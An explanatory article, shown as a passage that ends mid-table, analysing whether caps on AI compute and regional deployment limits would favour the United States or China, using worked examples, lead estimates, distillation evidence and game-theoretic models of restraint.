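# Do Limits on AI Compute and Regional Deployment Favour One Side? Unequal Effects on Rival Blocs

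## What compute caps and regional limits on AI are, and what makes a limit lopsided

Governments can limit artificial intelligence (AI) by restricting how much computing power goes into it, or by restricting who may use it and where. The United States already controls which advanced chips China may buy, and researchers have drafted agreements that would bind many countries at once. Analysts disagree about whom these proposals would help. After the summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, an analysis in The Brussels Times argued that a slowdown that also bound China would freeze the race while the United States still leads. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) argues that shared rules would more likely leave the United States at a disproportionate disadvantage.

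Both arguments start from an American lead, whose size analysts dispute, but reach opposite conclusions. Much of the disagreement comes from what kind of limit each side has in mind and whether it expects both powers to obey.

### Compute, training and running

Compute is the computing work that trains or runs AI models. Engineers measure the compute used in a single training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step. A country's compute is easier to measure by counting its chips or adding up how many operations per second they can perform (FLOP/s).

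Limits on AI tend to target compute because it is the easiest ingredient to control. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy, whereas chips are physical objects that inspectors can find and count and that sellers can withhold. Very few firms make the chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory used with them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the lithography machines for the most advanced production.

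Training, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, takes more compute than any other part of development. Once trained, the model uses a little compute for each answer, and a developer can run many copies at the same time. A training cap therefore limits how capable the best model becomes, but not how many copies of an existing model a country runs in its offices, laboratories or armed forces. A bloc with more chips can still run more copies under such a cap, and its advantage may even grow, because chips that can no longer train a bigger model are free for other work.

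### The forms a cap can take

The most direct form is a limit on the FLOP used in each training run. Runs above the limit may be banned or only supervised. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, includes both kinds of limit. It bans post-training, meaning further training of an existing model, above one limit and has an international authority monitor training runs above another.

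A cap on training runs deliberately leaves most computing alone. Switching off all AI chips would be very damaging where they produce economic value or support critical services, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) favours methods that rule out only large training runs and let permitted work continue. The weakness of such a cap is that developers are getting better at joining small clusters of chips into one large run. Koopmanschap and Barten add that dangerous capabilities may need less compute over time, so a cap that looks strict when signed may be loose a few years later.

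A ceiling on total compute stock limits how many chips, or how many FLOP/s, a company or country may hold. It restricts running models as well as training them, so it hurts a country that has already built AI into its economy most.

A freeze on growth lets everyone keep what they have but not add to it. Caps on chip production come close to this. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the policies in eight draft agreements and found production caps in two of them.

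Under an equal percentage cut, every party gives up the same share of its chips. A ratio limit sets one side's holdings as a proportion of the other's, for instance three chips for every five. Neither appears in the policy lists that Koopmanschap and Barten compiled, although ratios have a long history in naval arms control. The omission of ratios matters because a ratio is the only one of these forms that explicitly specifies which side may hold more chips.

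### Three kinds of regional limit

Regional deployment limits restrict AI by territory, and the label covers rules that have little in common with one another.

Some limits govern who may use a model. According to AI Central's *Tug-of-War*, on June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the American company Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for people who were not US nationals. The restriction lasted about eighteen days. It applied by nationality, whereas a purely territorial limit would shut out everyone in a named country, regardless of nationality.

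Other limits govern where data centres may be built. One of the eight draft agreements would gather chips into monitored facilities, which in effect restricts their location. Local opposition can also restrict location without a treaty. The Brussels Times reports that opposition from residents blocked or delayed some 75 American projects, worth $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026.

A third kind of limit would govern where military AI may operate. Two navies might agree to keep autonomous drones out of a strait but remain free to build as many as they like and station them elsewhere.

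Different limits burden different parties. An access limit takes customers from the supplier's companies and leaves users in the territory to find a substitute, perhaps from the rival bloc. A limit on sites hurts whichever side is short of power or permits at home and wants to build abroad. A military exclusion zone favours the state whose forces can return to the zone fastest if the agreement collapses.

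### Three tests of an asymmetric effect

A limit has an asymmetric effect when it changes the relative position of two sides, whether or not its terms are equal. People who call a limit unfair may mean that one side must change its behaviour now, that one side's relative position is worse than it would have been without the limit, or that the limit reduces one side's future growth.

Suppose country A holds 100 units of compute and country B holds 20. Without a limit, A would have 200 units in two years and B, growing faster from a lower base, would have 80, so A's lead would shrink from 5:1 to 2.5:1. If the two countries freeze their stocks instead, both must cancel their orders, so they come out even on the first question. B ends up in a worse relative position than it would have without the freeze, because A's lead stays at 5:1. But A gives up more growth, 100 units against B's 60. A can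 therefore correctly claim that it made the larger sacrifice, and B can correctly claim that the freeze locked it into second place.

Other limits on the same two countries give other answers.

| Limit | Change required now | A and B after two years | Whose position worsens | Units forgone by A and by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 200 and 80 (2.5 to 1) | – | – |
| Freeze | Both stop buying | 100 and 20 (5 to 1) | B | 100 and 60 |
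| Ceiling of 60 units each | A switches off 40 units | 60 and 60 (1 to 1) | A | 140 and 20 |
| Cut of 20 per cent, then a freeze | Both switch off a fifth and stop buying | 80 and 16 (5 to 1) | B | 120 and 64 |
| Ratio of 5 to 1, with A free to grow | B slows its buying | 200 and 40 (5 to 1) | B | 0 and 40 |

Whether a freeze favours one side depends on how fast each side was forecast to grow without it. If B would have grown no faster than A, the freeze would have left their relative position unchanged. Negotiators who disagree about which side is catching up will therefore disagree about whether a freeze is neutral, even when they agree on how many chips each side has today.

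The table does not cover a ceiling on each training run, because such a ceiling does not change how many chips each side has. If only A trains models large enough to hit the ceiling, only A must change its plans, and B can keep closing the gap between their best models until it reaches the ceiling too. A still has five times as many chips as B for running experiments and trained models. How much A loses depends on how much military and economic power comes from having the best model and how much comes from the number of copies running.

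Compliance can matter more than the form of a limit. If A keeps to the freeze and B secretly goes on building, the two stand at 100 and 80 after two years, and A's lead has shrunk to 1.25 to 1. Dodge and Hochberg expect something close to this. They hold that American courts and agencies would enforce a treaty at home while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that Chinese developers did not comply, and that China, being behind, gains whenever everyone else slows down. The analysis in The Brussels Times assumes a slowdown that does bind China. It also notes that China is adding electricity generation much faster than the United States, so a ceiling would restrict China's future growth just as its own advantages began to matter. The two predictions can both be true, since The Brussels Times considers a limit that both powers keep, while Dodge and Hochberg expect only the United States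 to keep it.

The likelihood of secret building depends partly on its scale. Dodge and Hochberg think effective verification is impossible, largely because models are proprietary, the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign without any change an inspector could see, and computing time is hard to inspect or cap. They also cite precedents such as German breaches of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet record in the Cold War. Koopmanschap and Barten, who consider only technical feasibility, are more hopeful about large installations. Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Tens of thousands of chips would therefore be hard to hide in one undeclared building, but might not be if they were spread over many ordinary buildings. On hidden chips, Dodge and Hochberg's pessimism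 is more justified for a low ceiling than for a high one.

### The two blocs

A bloc is a leading AI power plus the states and firms that follow its rules or depend on its supplies. Each of the two powers now has a group of partners, but neither group's stated tasks include capping compute.

The United States launched its bloc, Pax Silica, in December 2025 to secure the supplies that AI needs, from critical minerals and energy to semiconductors and data centres. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) lists the first signatories as the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, and gives a total of 25 by August 2026. Those that joined later include India, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Germany, the Netherlands and the European Union, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Members signed a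 declaration of intent, which does not appear to bind them as a treaty would, according to Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions*.

On November 15, 2026, ten of the participants went a little further in the San Francisco Declaration, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). They called the protection of sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure a shared endeavour and resolved to set up working groups, whose proposed subjects include supply chain cooperation and security. The declaration calls AI "Super Intelligence". Business Standard's *India, US, 8 other nations sign declaration to safeguard AI supply chains* (2026) explains that Trump signed an executive order renaming the technology for the US government.

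China's counterpart is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement on July 16, 2026. They included China, Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, and most of the rest were from Africa and Asia (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). Eight more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, signed at the end of the month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November there were 38 founding members, and EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that China was the first of them to approve the agreement.

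WAICO's main functions are to harmonise technical standards, make AI systems work with one another and support open-source development, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). The draft agreement limits the organisation to civilian AI, according to Kazakhstan's account in Mail.ru's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту*, so it would be an unlikely place to negotiate a military zone.

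The membership lists are only a rough guide to the blocs. In August 2026 Kazakhstan belonged to both groups, which AI Central attributes to their different roles, since one deals with physical supplies and the other with standards and training. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, takes part in Pax Silica but has not signed its declaration. For a compute cap, dependence on suppliers matters more than formal membership. TSMC, ASML and the memory makers are all in countries that work with Washington, so a cap on the production of advanced chips would rely almost entirely on factories on the American side.

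### What different kinds of evidence can show

Numerical estimates of chips, training runs and growth can indicate whom a particular cap would bind and when, but they reveal little about how the two sides would respond, and they go out of date quickly. Formal models show what follows from stated assumptions about leads, copying and cheating, but not whether those assumptions fit Washington and Beijing. Researchers can measure the effects of past limits on chip exports and on access to AI models, but one side imposed those limits on the other, and no one knows what would have happened without them.

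The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s and the arms agreements of the Cold War show that rivals sometimes accept unequal limits, and the records show what they wanted in return. However, battleships are much easier to count than training runs. Studies that compare many agreements can find patterns that a single case would hide, but governments tend to sign agreements they already expect to keep, so it is hard to tell what effect an agreement had. Official statements and draft texts are good evidence of what governments and researchers ask for in public, but only weak evidence of what a government would accept in private.

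## Estimates of which side a compute cap would hold back

Forecasting who would lose most under a cap requires knowing how much compute each country has, how good its models are, and how much their quality depends on compute. Researchers published estimates of all three in 2026, and most of them put the United States ahead. They are less sure how much of China's progress depends on the American labs that a cap would slow.

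### The gap in compute

Estimates of the American advantage in compute range from about tenfold to about fiftyfold, mainly because they measure different things. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares companies' spending on compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much as the Chinese start-ups MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and OpenAI spent even more. This comparison leaves out larger Chinese companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance.

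According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, found that the top American labs have access to roughly 16 times as much AI compute as the top Chinese labs, even counting the chips that Chinese labs rent abroad. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* applies the same figure to the two countries as a whole. That comparison is looser because a country's stock includes chips that its top labs never use. The same article puts the gap in production at about 50 to 1.

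The gap between the US and China is wider in chip production than in access to compute because China gets so much of its compute from American chips. Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally, smuggle others and rent the largest share, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI compute by the end of 2027. Negotiators would have to decide which country's total these chips count toward before they could set a ceiling. For example, ByteDance runs a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway. Those chips would count toward Norway's total if the ceiling were based on location, and toward China's if it were based on who uses them.

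Spending plans suggest the gap will not close soon. Brookings reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned to spend just over $53 billion on AI across three years.

### The gap in models

The gap in model quality is much smaller. Epoch AI ranks models on its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. In data up to about the end of 2025, every model at the frontier of that index since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. The seven-month figure is a raw lead, meaning that the best Chinese model scores about as well as the best American model did seven months earlier.

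Other measures give different results. The Decoder reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be level with GPT-5, an American model eight months older, but adds that the centre probably has a political agenda. Fortune (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index found the gap between American and Chinese models had nearly closed by March 2026. Stanford used scores from Arena, a site where people vote on competing answers, and voters may miss differences that harder technical tests reveal. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, later became the first Chinese model to top Arena's coding ranking. These findings do not necessarily conflict, because a model can draw level in coding and still trail overall.

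The gap in months is uncertain even when measured on a single index. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, since January 2026. But Epoch AI also finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take nearly seven months. The two figures can differ because a strong closed model widens the gap in points as soon as it is released, while the gap in months grows only as time passes.

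Public release dates may also understate the American lead. ChinaTalk estimates that the lead is about two months longer, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out. The lead may also be growing. Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that open-weight models, which include many Chinese ones, were three to six months behind the frontier. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, as Washington tightened its rules on renting chips and American labs made their models harder to copy.

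### From compute to months of lead

Sixteen times the compute does not make a model sixteen times better. Each further gain in capability takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took, so the lead depends on how many doublings separate the two sides. Sixteen is four doublings. ChinaTalk reports that IFP used the historical relation between compute and capability to convert the 16-fold advantage into a lead of about 13 months, which works out at 3.25 months per doubling. If R is the ratio of American to Chinese compute,

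lead in months = 3.25 × log₂ R,

where log₂ R is the number of doublings. A tenfold advantage would give a lead of just under 11 months and a fiftyfold advantage about 18. The choice between a tenfold and a 16-fold estimate therefore matters less than it seems, since it changes the answer by only about two months.

Based on compute alone, Chinese labs should be 13 months behind, but Epoch finds them about seven months behind. IFP attributes much of the difference to distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, which it estimates recovers about 6.5 months, half the lead. 80,000 Hours says the benefit is equal to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips, which fits the formula because fourfold is two doublings.

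The remaining 6.5 months are close to Epoch's seven, but the match may be partly luck. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese labs gain from more than distillation. They can also wait a few months and buy training data cheaply, copy methods that American labs have already proved, pick up ideas from published work, or benefit from theft. All these channels together can be called diffusion. If diffusion saves Chinese labs more than 6.5 months and the true American lead is about nine, they would be over 15 months behind without it, and compute alone would no longer explain the whole gap.

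### How much Chinese labs gain from distillation

American labs now use more than half of their computing resources on techniques related to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions to a problem and learns from those that work. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* explains that Chinese labs can avoid much of this computation through distillation, which means training on the answers that the resulting American models give. One small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent after it trained on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's own best model. This shows that distillation works, but not how much Chinese labs gain from American models. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that without distillation the gap between American and Chinese labs, which the article puts at three to six months,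 could almost double.

Epoch's evidence weakly supports the same conclusion. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller ones, the compute savings were severalfold on one science test and roughly several hundredfold on a mathematics test, which suggests that the estimate depends heavily on the choice of test. Olmo 3, an open model whose developers used distillation among other methods, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data. Epoch concludes that distillation probably makes compute go several times further but does not make up for a tenfold shortage. IFP's factor of four is within that range.

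Some people who build models think the benefit of distillation is smaller. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) writes from experience at the AI company Zyphra that distilled data mostly prepares a model for reinforcement learning, which produces the large gains. Chinese labs could also hire experts in China to write the same material, but they distil because it is far cheaper. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* examines Anthropic's account of what three Chinese labs did with its Claude models and judges the effect very mixed. If these writers are right, China would lose less than 6.5 months without American models to copy.

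The estimate can now be tested, because ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to hide their models' full reasoning and to flag attempts at extraction. Anthropic says that early evidence suggests a fall of 90 to 99 per cent in the data that distillers collect, though it expects them to find ways around the new defences. Hiding the reasoning protects software skills less well than some others, because many of a model's actions when it writes software run on the user's own machine, where a rival can still record each step. If the defences hold and IFP is right, the Chinese lag should grow towards 13 months. The nine-month lag that Tom's Hardware mentions would be a move in that direction, but Washington restricted chip rental in the same period, so it would be hard to tell which measure had caused the change.

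### One example under every form of cap

The table applies the formula to each form of cap, starting with 16 units of compute for the United States and 1 for China. The results are calculated from IFP's two figures and are not a forecast. The last column ignores distillation.

| Cap | United States and China afterwards | Ratio | Lead from compute alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 and 1 | 16 to 1 | 13 months |
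| The United States alone gives up half | 8 and 1 | 8 to 1 | 9.75 months |
| Both give up half | 8 and 0.5 | 16 to 1 | 13 months |
| Both freeze their stocks | 16 and 1 | 16 to 1 | 13 months |
| Ceiling of 4 units each, at first | 4 and 1 | 4 to 1 | 6.5 months |
| The same ceiling once China reaches it | 4 and 4 | 1 to 1 | None |
| Ratio of 5 to 3, once China fills its share | 16 and 9.6 | 5 to 3 | 2.4 months |
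| Ceiling on each run, below both sides' largest runs | 16 and 1 | 16 to 1 in stock, 1 to 1 in run size | None from run size |

Halving American compute removes 3.25 months from the 13-month lead the United States would have without distillation. Chinese labs have already recovered half of those 13 months by distillation, so the actual lead is only about 6.5 months. If distillation is worth a fixed 6.5 months, the cut reduces the actual lead by half, to 3.25 months. If distillation instead recovers half of whatever lead there is, the cut reduces it by a quarter, to just under five months. Nobody has measured whether the months recovered by distillation are fixed or depend on the size of the lead.

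The answer also depends on the assumption that the lead grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio. If the lead instead rose linearly with the ratio, going from 8 to 1 up to 16 to 1 would add eight times as much to it as going from 1 to 1 up to 2 to 1. Halving American compute would then shorten the lead by about seven months, to about six, which is more than twice the reduction under the logarithmic rule. The equal cut and the freeze would still leave the lead at 13 months, because neither changes the ratio. These two results are the most robust in the table, and they hold under any rule that depends only on the ratio.

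A cap could, however, change how many months of lead a given compute ratio represents. The 13 months can be read as the time since American labs had the compute that Chinese labs have now, counting improvements in algorithms as extra compute. On that reading, this combined compute must be growing about thirteenfold a year. If a cap on both countries slowed the growth to fourfold a year, the same 16-fold advantage would represent a lead of 24 months. The leader would be no further ahead in capability, but the follower would take longer to reach the leader's current level.

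The effect of a ceiling on each training run depends on its level. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP and xAI's Grok 4 about 5 × 10^26, and marks both figures as speculative. Its estimates for DeepSeek-R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking are close to 4 × 10^24. A ceiling of 10^25 FLOP would have blocked the two American models and allowed both Chinese ones. A ceiling of 10^24, the threshold in one draft treaty, would have blocked all four.

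Even the lower ceiling could leave most of the work that now improves models unrestricted. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how OpenAI and Anthropic divide their combined compute. The share used for pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from a mass of text, was 67 per cent in early 2024 and is projected to fall to 7 per cent by late 2026, while post-training's share rises from about 5 to 55 per cent. A cap written only for pre-training would therefore restrict a small and shrinking part of American development.

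### If only the United States slowed down

Many Americans who oppose a slowdown assume that China would carry on at the same speed. ChinaTalk disputes this by working through two ways the United States might slow down alone.

In one scenario, the government restricts the inputs companies can use for AI development, for instance by limiting compute or the use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk expects this to erase a chunk of the American lead, but probably not all of it. Chinese labs would have less new American work to follow, and because capability grows with the logarithm of compute, even a large loss of compute would set American labs back relatively little.

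In the other case, American labs keep building but hold each new model back longer for testing. Suppose they add six months, and that learning from American models saves Chinese labs about six months. Chinese labs then lose roughly six months of new models to learn from, so the true gap may not change much and might even widen. The public gap, however, would shrink at first. If the visible lead was seven months and American labs released nothing for six, Chinese labs working at their old pace would appear to be only a month behind. A government that judged the race by public rankings might panic and abandon the policy while its labs were still well ahead. The argument also holds only if American labs keep their unreleased models secure, since a Chinese lab that stole one could learn from it before its release.

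*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, makes detailed proposals for the first kind of slowdown. It starts with a temporary pause, which regulators could enforce by making companies use all their compute to serve outside customers. A longer-lasting version would require companies to devote, say, at least 70 per cent of their compute to outside customers and at least 25 per cent to safety research that they publish. They would have to publish it because regulators would find it hard to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable. If a company used its safety allowance to improve its models, it would have to share the results with its competitors.

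Another option would let companies use only models at least nine months old to help with AI research. The most ambitious option would set a maximum level of risk, for example a 1 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe per month, and have outside assessors judge whether each company was below it.

The floors would be a severe limit, leaving only 5 per cent of compute for making models more capable. The AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would contribute as much as another 5 per cent. Suppose that American and Chinese labs both now use two-thirds of their compute for development, and that only the American share falls, to a tenth. The American advantage in development compute would shrink from 16-fold to 2.4-fold. By the formula, a 2.4-fold advantage gives a lead of about four months, which is less than IFP thinks distillation recovers. Distillation cannot by itself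 carry a lab past the model it copies, but the American lead could eventually disappear. ChinaTalk's reassurance therefore holds better for a moderate cut than for floors this high over a long period.

The AI Futures Project does not recommend keeping limits for long if China refuses to join. It puts the raw American lead at about four to eight months and estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Catching up would take longer than the lead suggests because Chinese labs would run out of new American models and algorithms to use. If China needed a year to cover four to eight months of American progress, it would be advancing at between a third and two-thirds of the American pace. The United States could use the time to reduce risk, then speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. The one-year estimate is a judgement that the article does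 not support with a calculation, so it may be off by several months either way.

American companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined foreign government, so a faster American advance might give China better models to steal. The AI Futures Project suggests that a slowdown, combined with rapid improvements in security, could give the United States a larger lead later.

### Does scarcity make Chinese labs more efficient?

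If Chinese labs use their chips more efficiently because they have fewer of them, a cap that forced American labs to economise might remove a Chinese advantage. It might also make competition depend more on efficiency, which Chinese labs have had more practice at.

There is a case that scarce compute helps labs innovate. Epoch grants that a lab short of compute has good reason to take risks on unusual algorithms, while a lab planning an enormous run tends to keep to proven methods because failure would be so expensive. DeepSeek has developed well-known methods for saving compute, and Epoch estimates that it trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute OpenAI used for the comparable o1, although the figure for o1 is little more than a guess. Brookings also attributes the Chinese industry's focus on efficiency partly to its limited access to compute and capital.

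The case against is stronger at present. Labs find better algorithms by running experiments, which take up most of their compute. Some discoveries, including the Transformer design behind modern language models, save more compute as training runs get larger, so they help richer labs most. Richer labs also attract more talent. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Google and OpenAI had plenty of compute when they developed the Transformer-based language model and the reasoning model. When DeepSeek publishes a method, American labs can use it too.

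All this evidence comes from a period without a cap. A low ceiling on each training run would make discoveries that help mainly at large scale less useful, and it would favour labs that already know how to get more from small runs. This might give Chinese labs an early advantage, but there is no clear reason they would keep it, since American labs would still have more chips for experiments and could also learn to get more from small runs.

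### What could reverse the result

The most likely source of error in these estimates is the compute used to run models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued that America's larger total stock of compute would matter more for the economy than a brief lead on benchmarks. Chinese companies have felt the compute shortage most when running models. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reports that after Moonshot released its Kimi K2 model, the company admitted that the service was very slow. If AI systems start to do much of the research that improves AI, the side that can run more copies will improve its models faster, and a cap on each training run would not stop this. The country with more chips could also switch them back to training if the agreement collapsed.

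Chips and electricity matter mainly through their effect on growth. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian points out that industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and that a shortage of advanced chips and memory is what holds back Chinese AI. Cheap power helps China run less efficient chips but does not relieve that shortage. Epoch thinks the gap in capabilities is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years but is less sure about later years. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese plan to catch up in chip production over about ten years and to stay close behind in the meantime by smuggling chips and copying American technology.

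These forecasts suggest that a freeze in 2026 would favour the United States less than one might expect. If the American lead is 16 to 1 in compute stocks and 50 to 1 in production, it should widen without an agreement, unless China keeps getting American chips. An immediate freeze would then keep China from falling further behind. Anthropic, which would gain commercially from tighter restrictions on its Chinese rivals, claims that closing the loopholes on chips and distillation might secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. A freeze signed in the mid-2030s, by contrast, could hold China back just as its own factories caught up.

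Chinese labs might also stop depending on American models. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned the company's AI division from distilling any models but its own. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, a Chinese news outlet paraphrased him as saying that distillation could help ByteDance catch up but would make it hard to pull ahead. An American slowdown would at first hurt labs that rely on distillation, but a long one would give them time and a strong reason to learn to do without it.

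An equal ceiling on compute needs much stricter inspection than a freeze, because unreported chips could shift the balance more. Under a freeze that kept the United States ahead by 16 to 1, China could hide as many chips as it had declared and reduce the ratio only to 8 to 1, which by the formula would shorten the US lead by 3.25 months. It would have to hide fifteen times its declared stock to draw level. Under an equal ceiling of 4 units each, hiding 4 more units would put China ahead by 2 to 1.

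## Formal models of restraint between a leader and a follower

A government may reject a limit that would benefit it because the limit would benefit its rival more. Political scientists call this the problem of relative gains, and Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, treats it as one of the main obstacles to agreement between states. No higher authority protects states, so each has to worry about partners that grow stronger than it does. Grieco expects a state to stay out of an arrangement, or leave it, if its partners gain more, even when its own gain would be large.

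Grieco expresses the value of a deal to a state as

V − k(W − V),

where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k, which is always above zero, measures how much the state minds a gap. The table applies this to a limit that would gain country A 25 and country B 60. These figures come from Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*; the last row adds an offset.

| Outcome | A's gain | B's gain | Value to A if k = 0.7 | Value to A if k = 1 |
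|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Limit | 25 | 60 | 0.5 | −10 |
| Limit, with B giving A an offset of 10 | 35 | 50 | 24.5 | 20 |

Both countries gain from the limit, but A refuses it if k is above 0.71. With a modest offset, A accepts it.

Lieshout uses the numbers to criticise the formula. At k = 0.7 country A accepts although B gains more than twice as much, which contradicts the rule that a state refuses whenever its partner gains more. Lieshout also objects that Grieco ignores what happens without a deal. A state facing destruction will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more. Suppose an AI race without limits would leave A and B each 40 worse off, rather than unchanged. A would then accept the unequal limit at any k below 1.86. Governments that think a race endangers both sides should be more willing to accept a limit that helps the other side more.

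Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, agrees that relative gains impede cooperation between two states but expects a much weaker effect when more than two compete, or when the situation was not a prisoner's dilemma to begin with. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. A limit negotiated by Washington and Beijing alone comes close to the case in which Snidal expects relative gains to impede cooperation most.

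Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, attributes states' concern about relative gains to the constraints they face, whereas earlier work had mostly attributed it to their preferences. One such constraint is the cost of war. According to an essay published by E-IR, prospects for cooperation are poor when that cost is low and better when it is high enough to deter conflict. By that reasoning, nuclear weapons leave the United States and China some room to agree on limits, unless one of them expects AI to give the other a way to win a war.

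Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993) continued the dispute in a joint exchange. Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoid the realist argument and that Powell's model leaves out other reasons to care about a gap. Snidal answered with a further proof.

### How long a halted leader stays ahead

A leader deciding whether to hold back also needs to know how much time it has. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this for one leader and one follower. Capability runs from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each month, the follower's own research adds an amount *a* to its capability and diffusion closes a fixed share *δ* of the remaining gap *G*, so its speed is *a* + *δG*.

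If the leader halts, the gap shrinks at exactly that speed:

dG/dt = −(a + δG).

Starting from a gap of G₀, the solution is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ.

The follower draws level when G(t) reaches zero, which happens when e^(δt) = 1 + δG₀/a. Writing u for δG₀/a, the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt, gives the catch-up time:

T* = ln(1 + u)/δ.

Suppose a follower is six months behind the leader and has been keeping pace. If one unit is a month of the leader's earlier progress, the gap is 6 units and the follower covers 1 unit a month. If diffusion supplies 0.8 of that unit and the follower's own research supplies 0.2, then δ is 0.8/6, or 0.133, u is 4, and T* is ln 5/0.133, or about 12 months.

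The follower takes twice as long as its raw lag to catch up because it has less left to copy as the gap closes. The gap is 3.5 units three months after the halt, 1.9 after six months and 0.8 after nine. By the end, the follower is relying only on its own research and moving at a fifth of its original speed.

Gan takes both the twelve months and the raw lead as inputs from the AI Futures Project's estimates, then calculates how much diffusion they imply. Diffusion must supply about 80 per cent of the follower's progress with a six-month lead, 94 per cent with a four-month lead, and 58 per cent with an eight-month lead.

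If diffusion supplied only half of China's progress, the formula would turn a six-month lead into 8.3 months. Writers such as Beren, who doubt that distillation explains much of Chinese labs' progress, should therefore expect the American lead to disappear sooner after a halt, unless other channels of diffusion compensate.

For a given gap in capability, slower diffusion always lengthens the catch-up time, so these results don't imply that a leader benefits from being easy to copy. In Gan's full model, which also lets compute grow and lets better AI speed up research, halving the rate of diffusion (representing better security at the leader's labs) adds 2.9 months. Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter (representing restrictions on hardware) adds 1.5 months.

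### How slowly the leader can go

A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead indefinitely, provided it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. If the leader's speed is v, the gap tends towards

G* = (v − a)/δ.

When v is at least a, this resting point is zero or more and the follower never overtakes. When v is lower, the follower eventually overtakes unless the leader reaches the end of the scale first. In the example, the threshold is a fifth of the leader's former pace.

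A leader that halved its pace would never lose first place, but its lead would shrink until the follower could catch up in about 6.9 months if the leader halted, down from 12. A later emergency stop would therefore be much riskier.

In Gan's full model, the leader needs little research compute to keep pace with the follower. The follower's own research runs at 13 per cent of the leader's full-speed pace at the same capability and date. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research, so the leader can match the follower's pace with under 2 per cent of its usual research compute, or about 0.86 per cent of all its compute. If the leader devotes only 0.5 per cent of its compute to research and 25 per cent to safety, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

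### What it costs to deter a breakout

An agreement lets both sides stop, but each then has a reason to continue in secret. Gan represents the choice with four payoffs. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5 and 2.5 | 0.6 and 3.2 |
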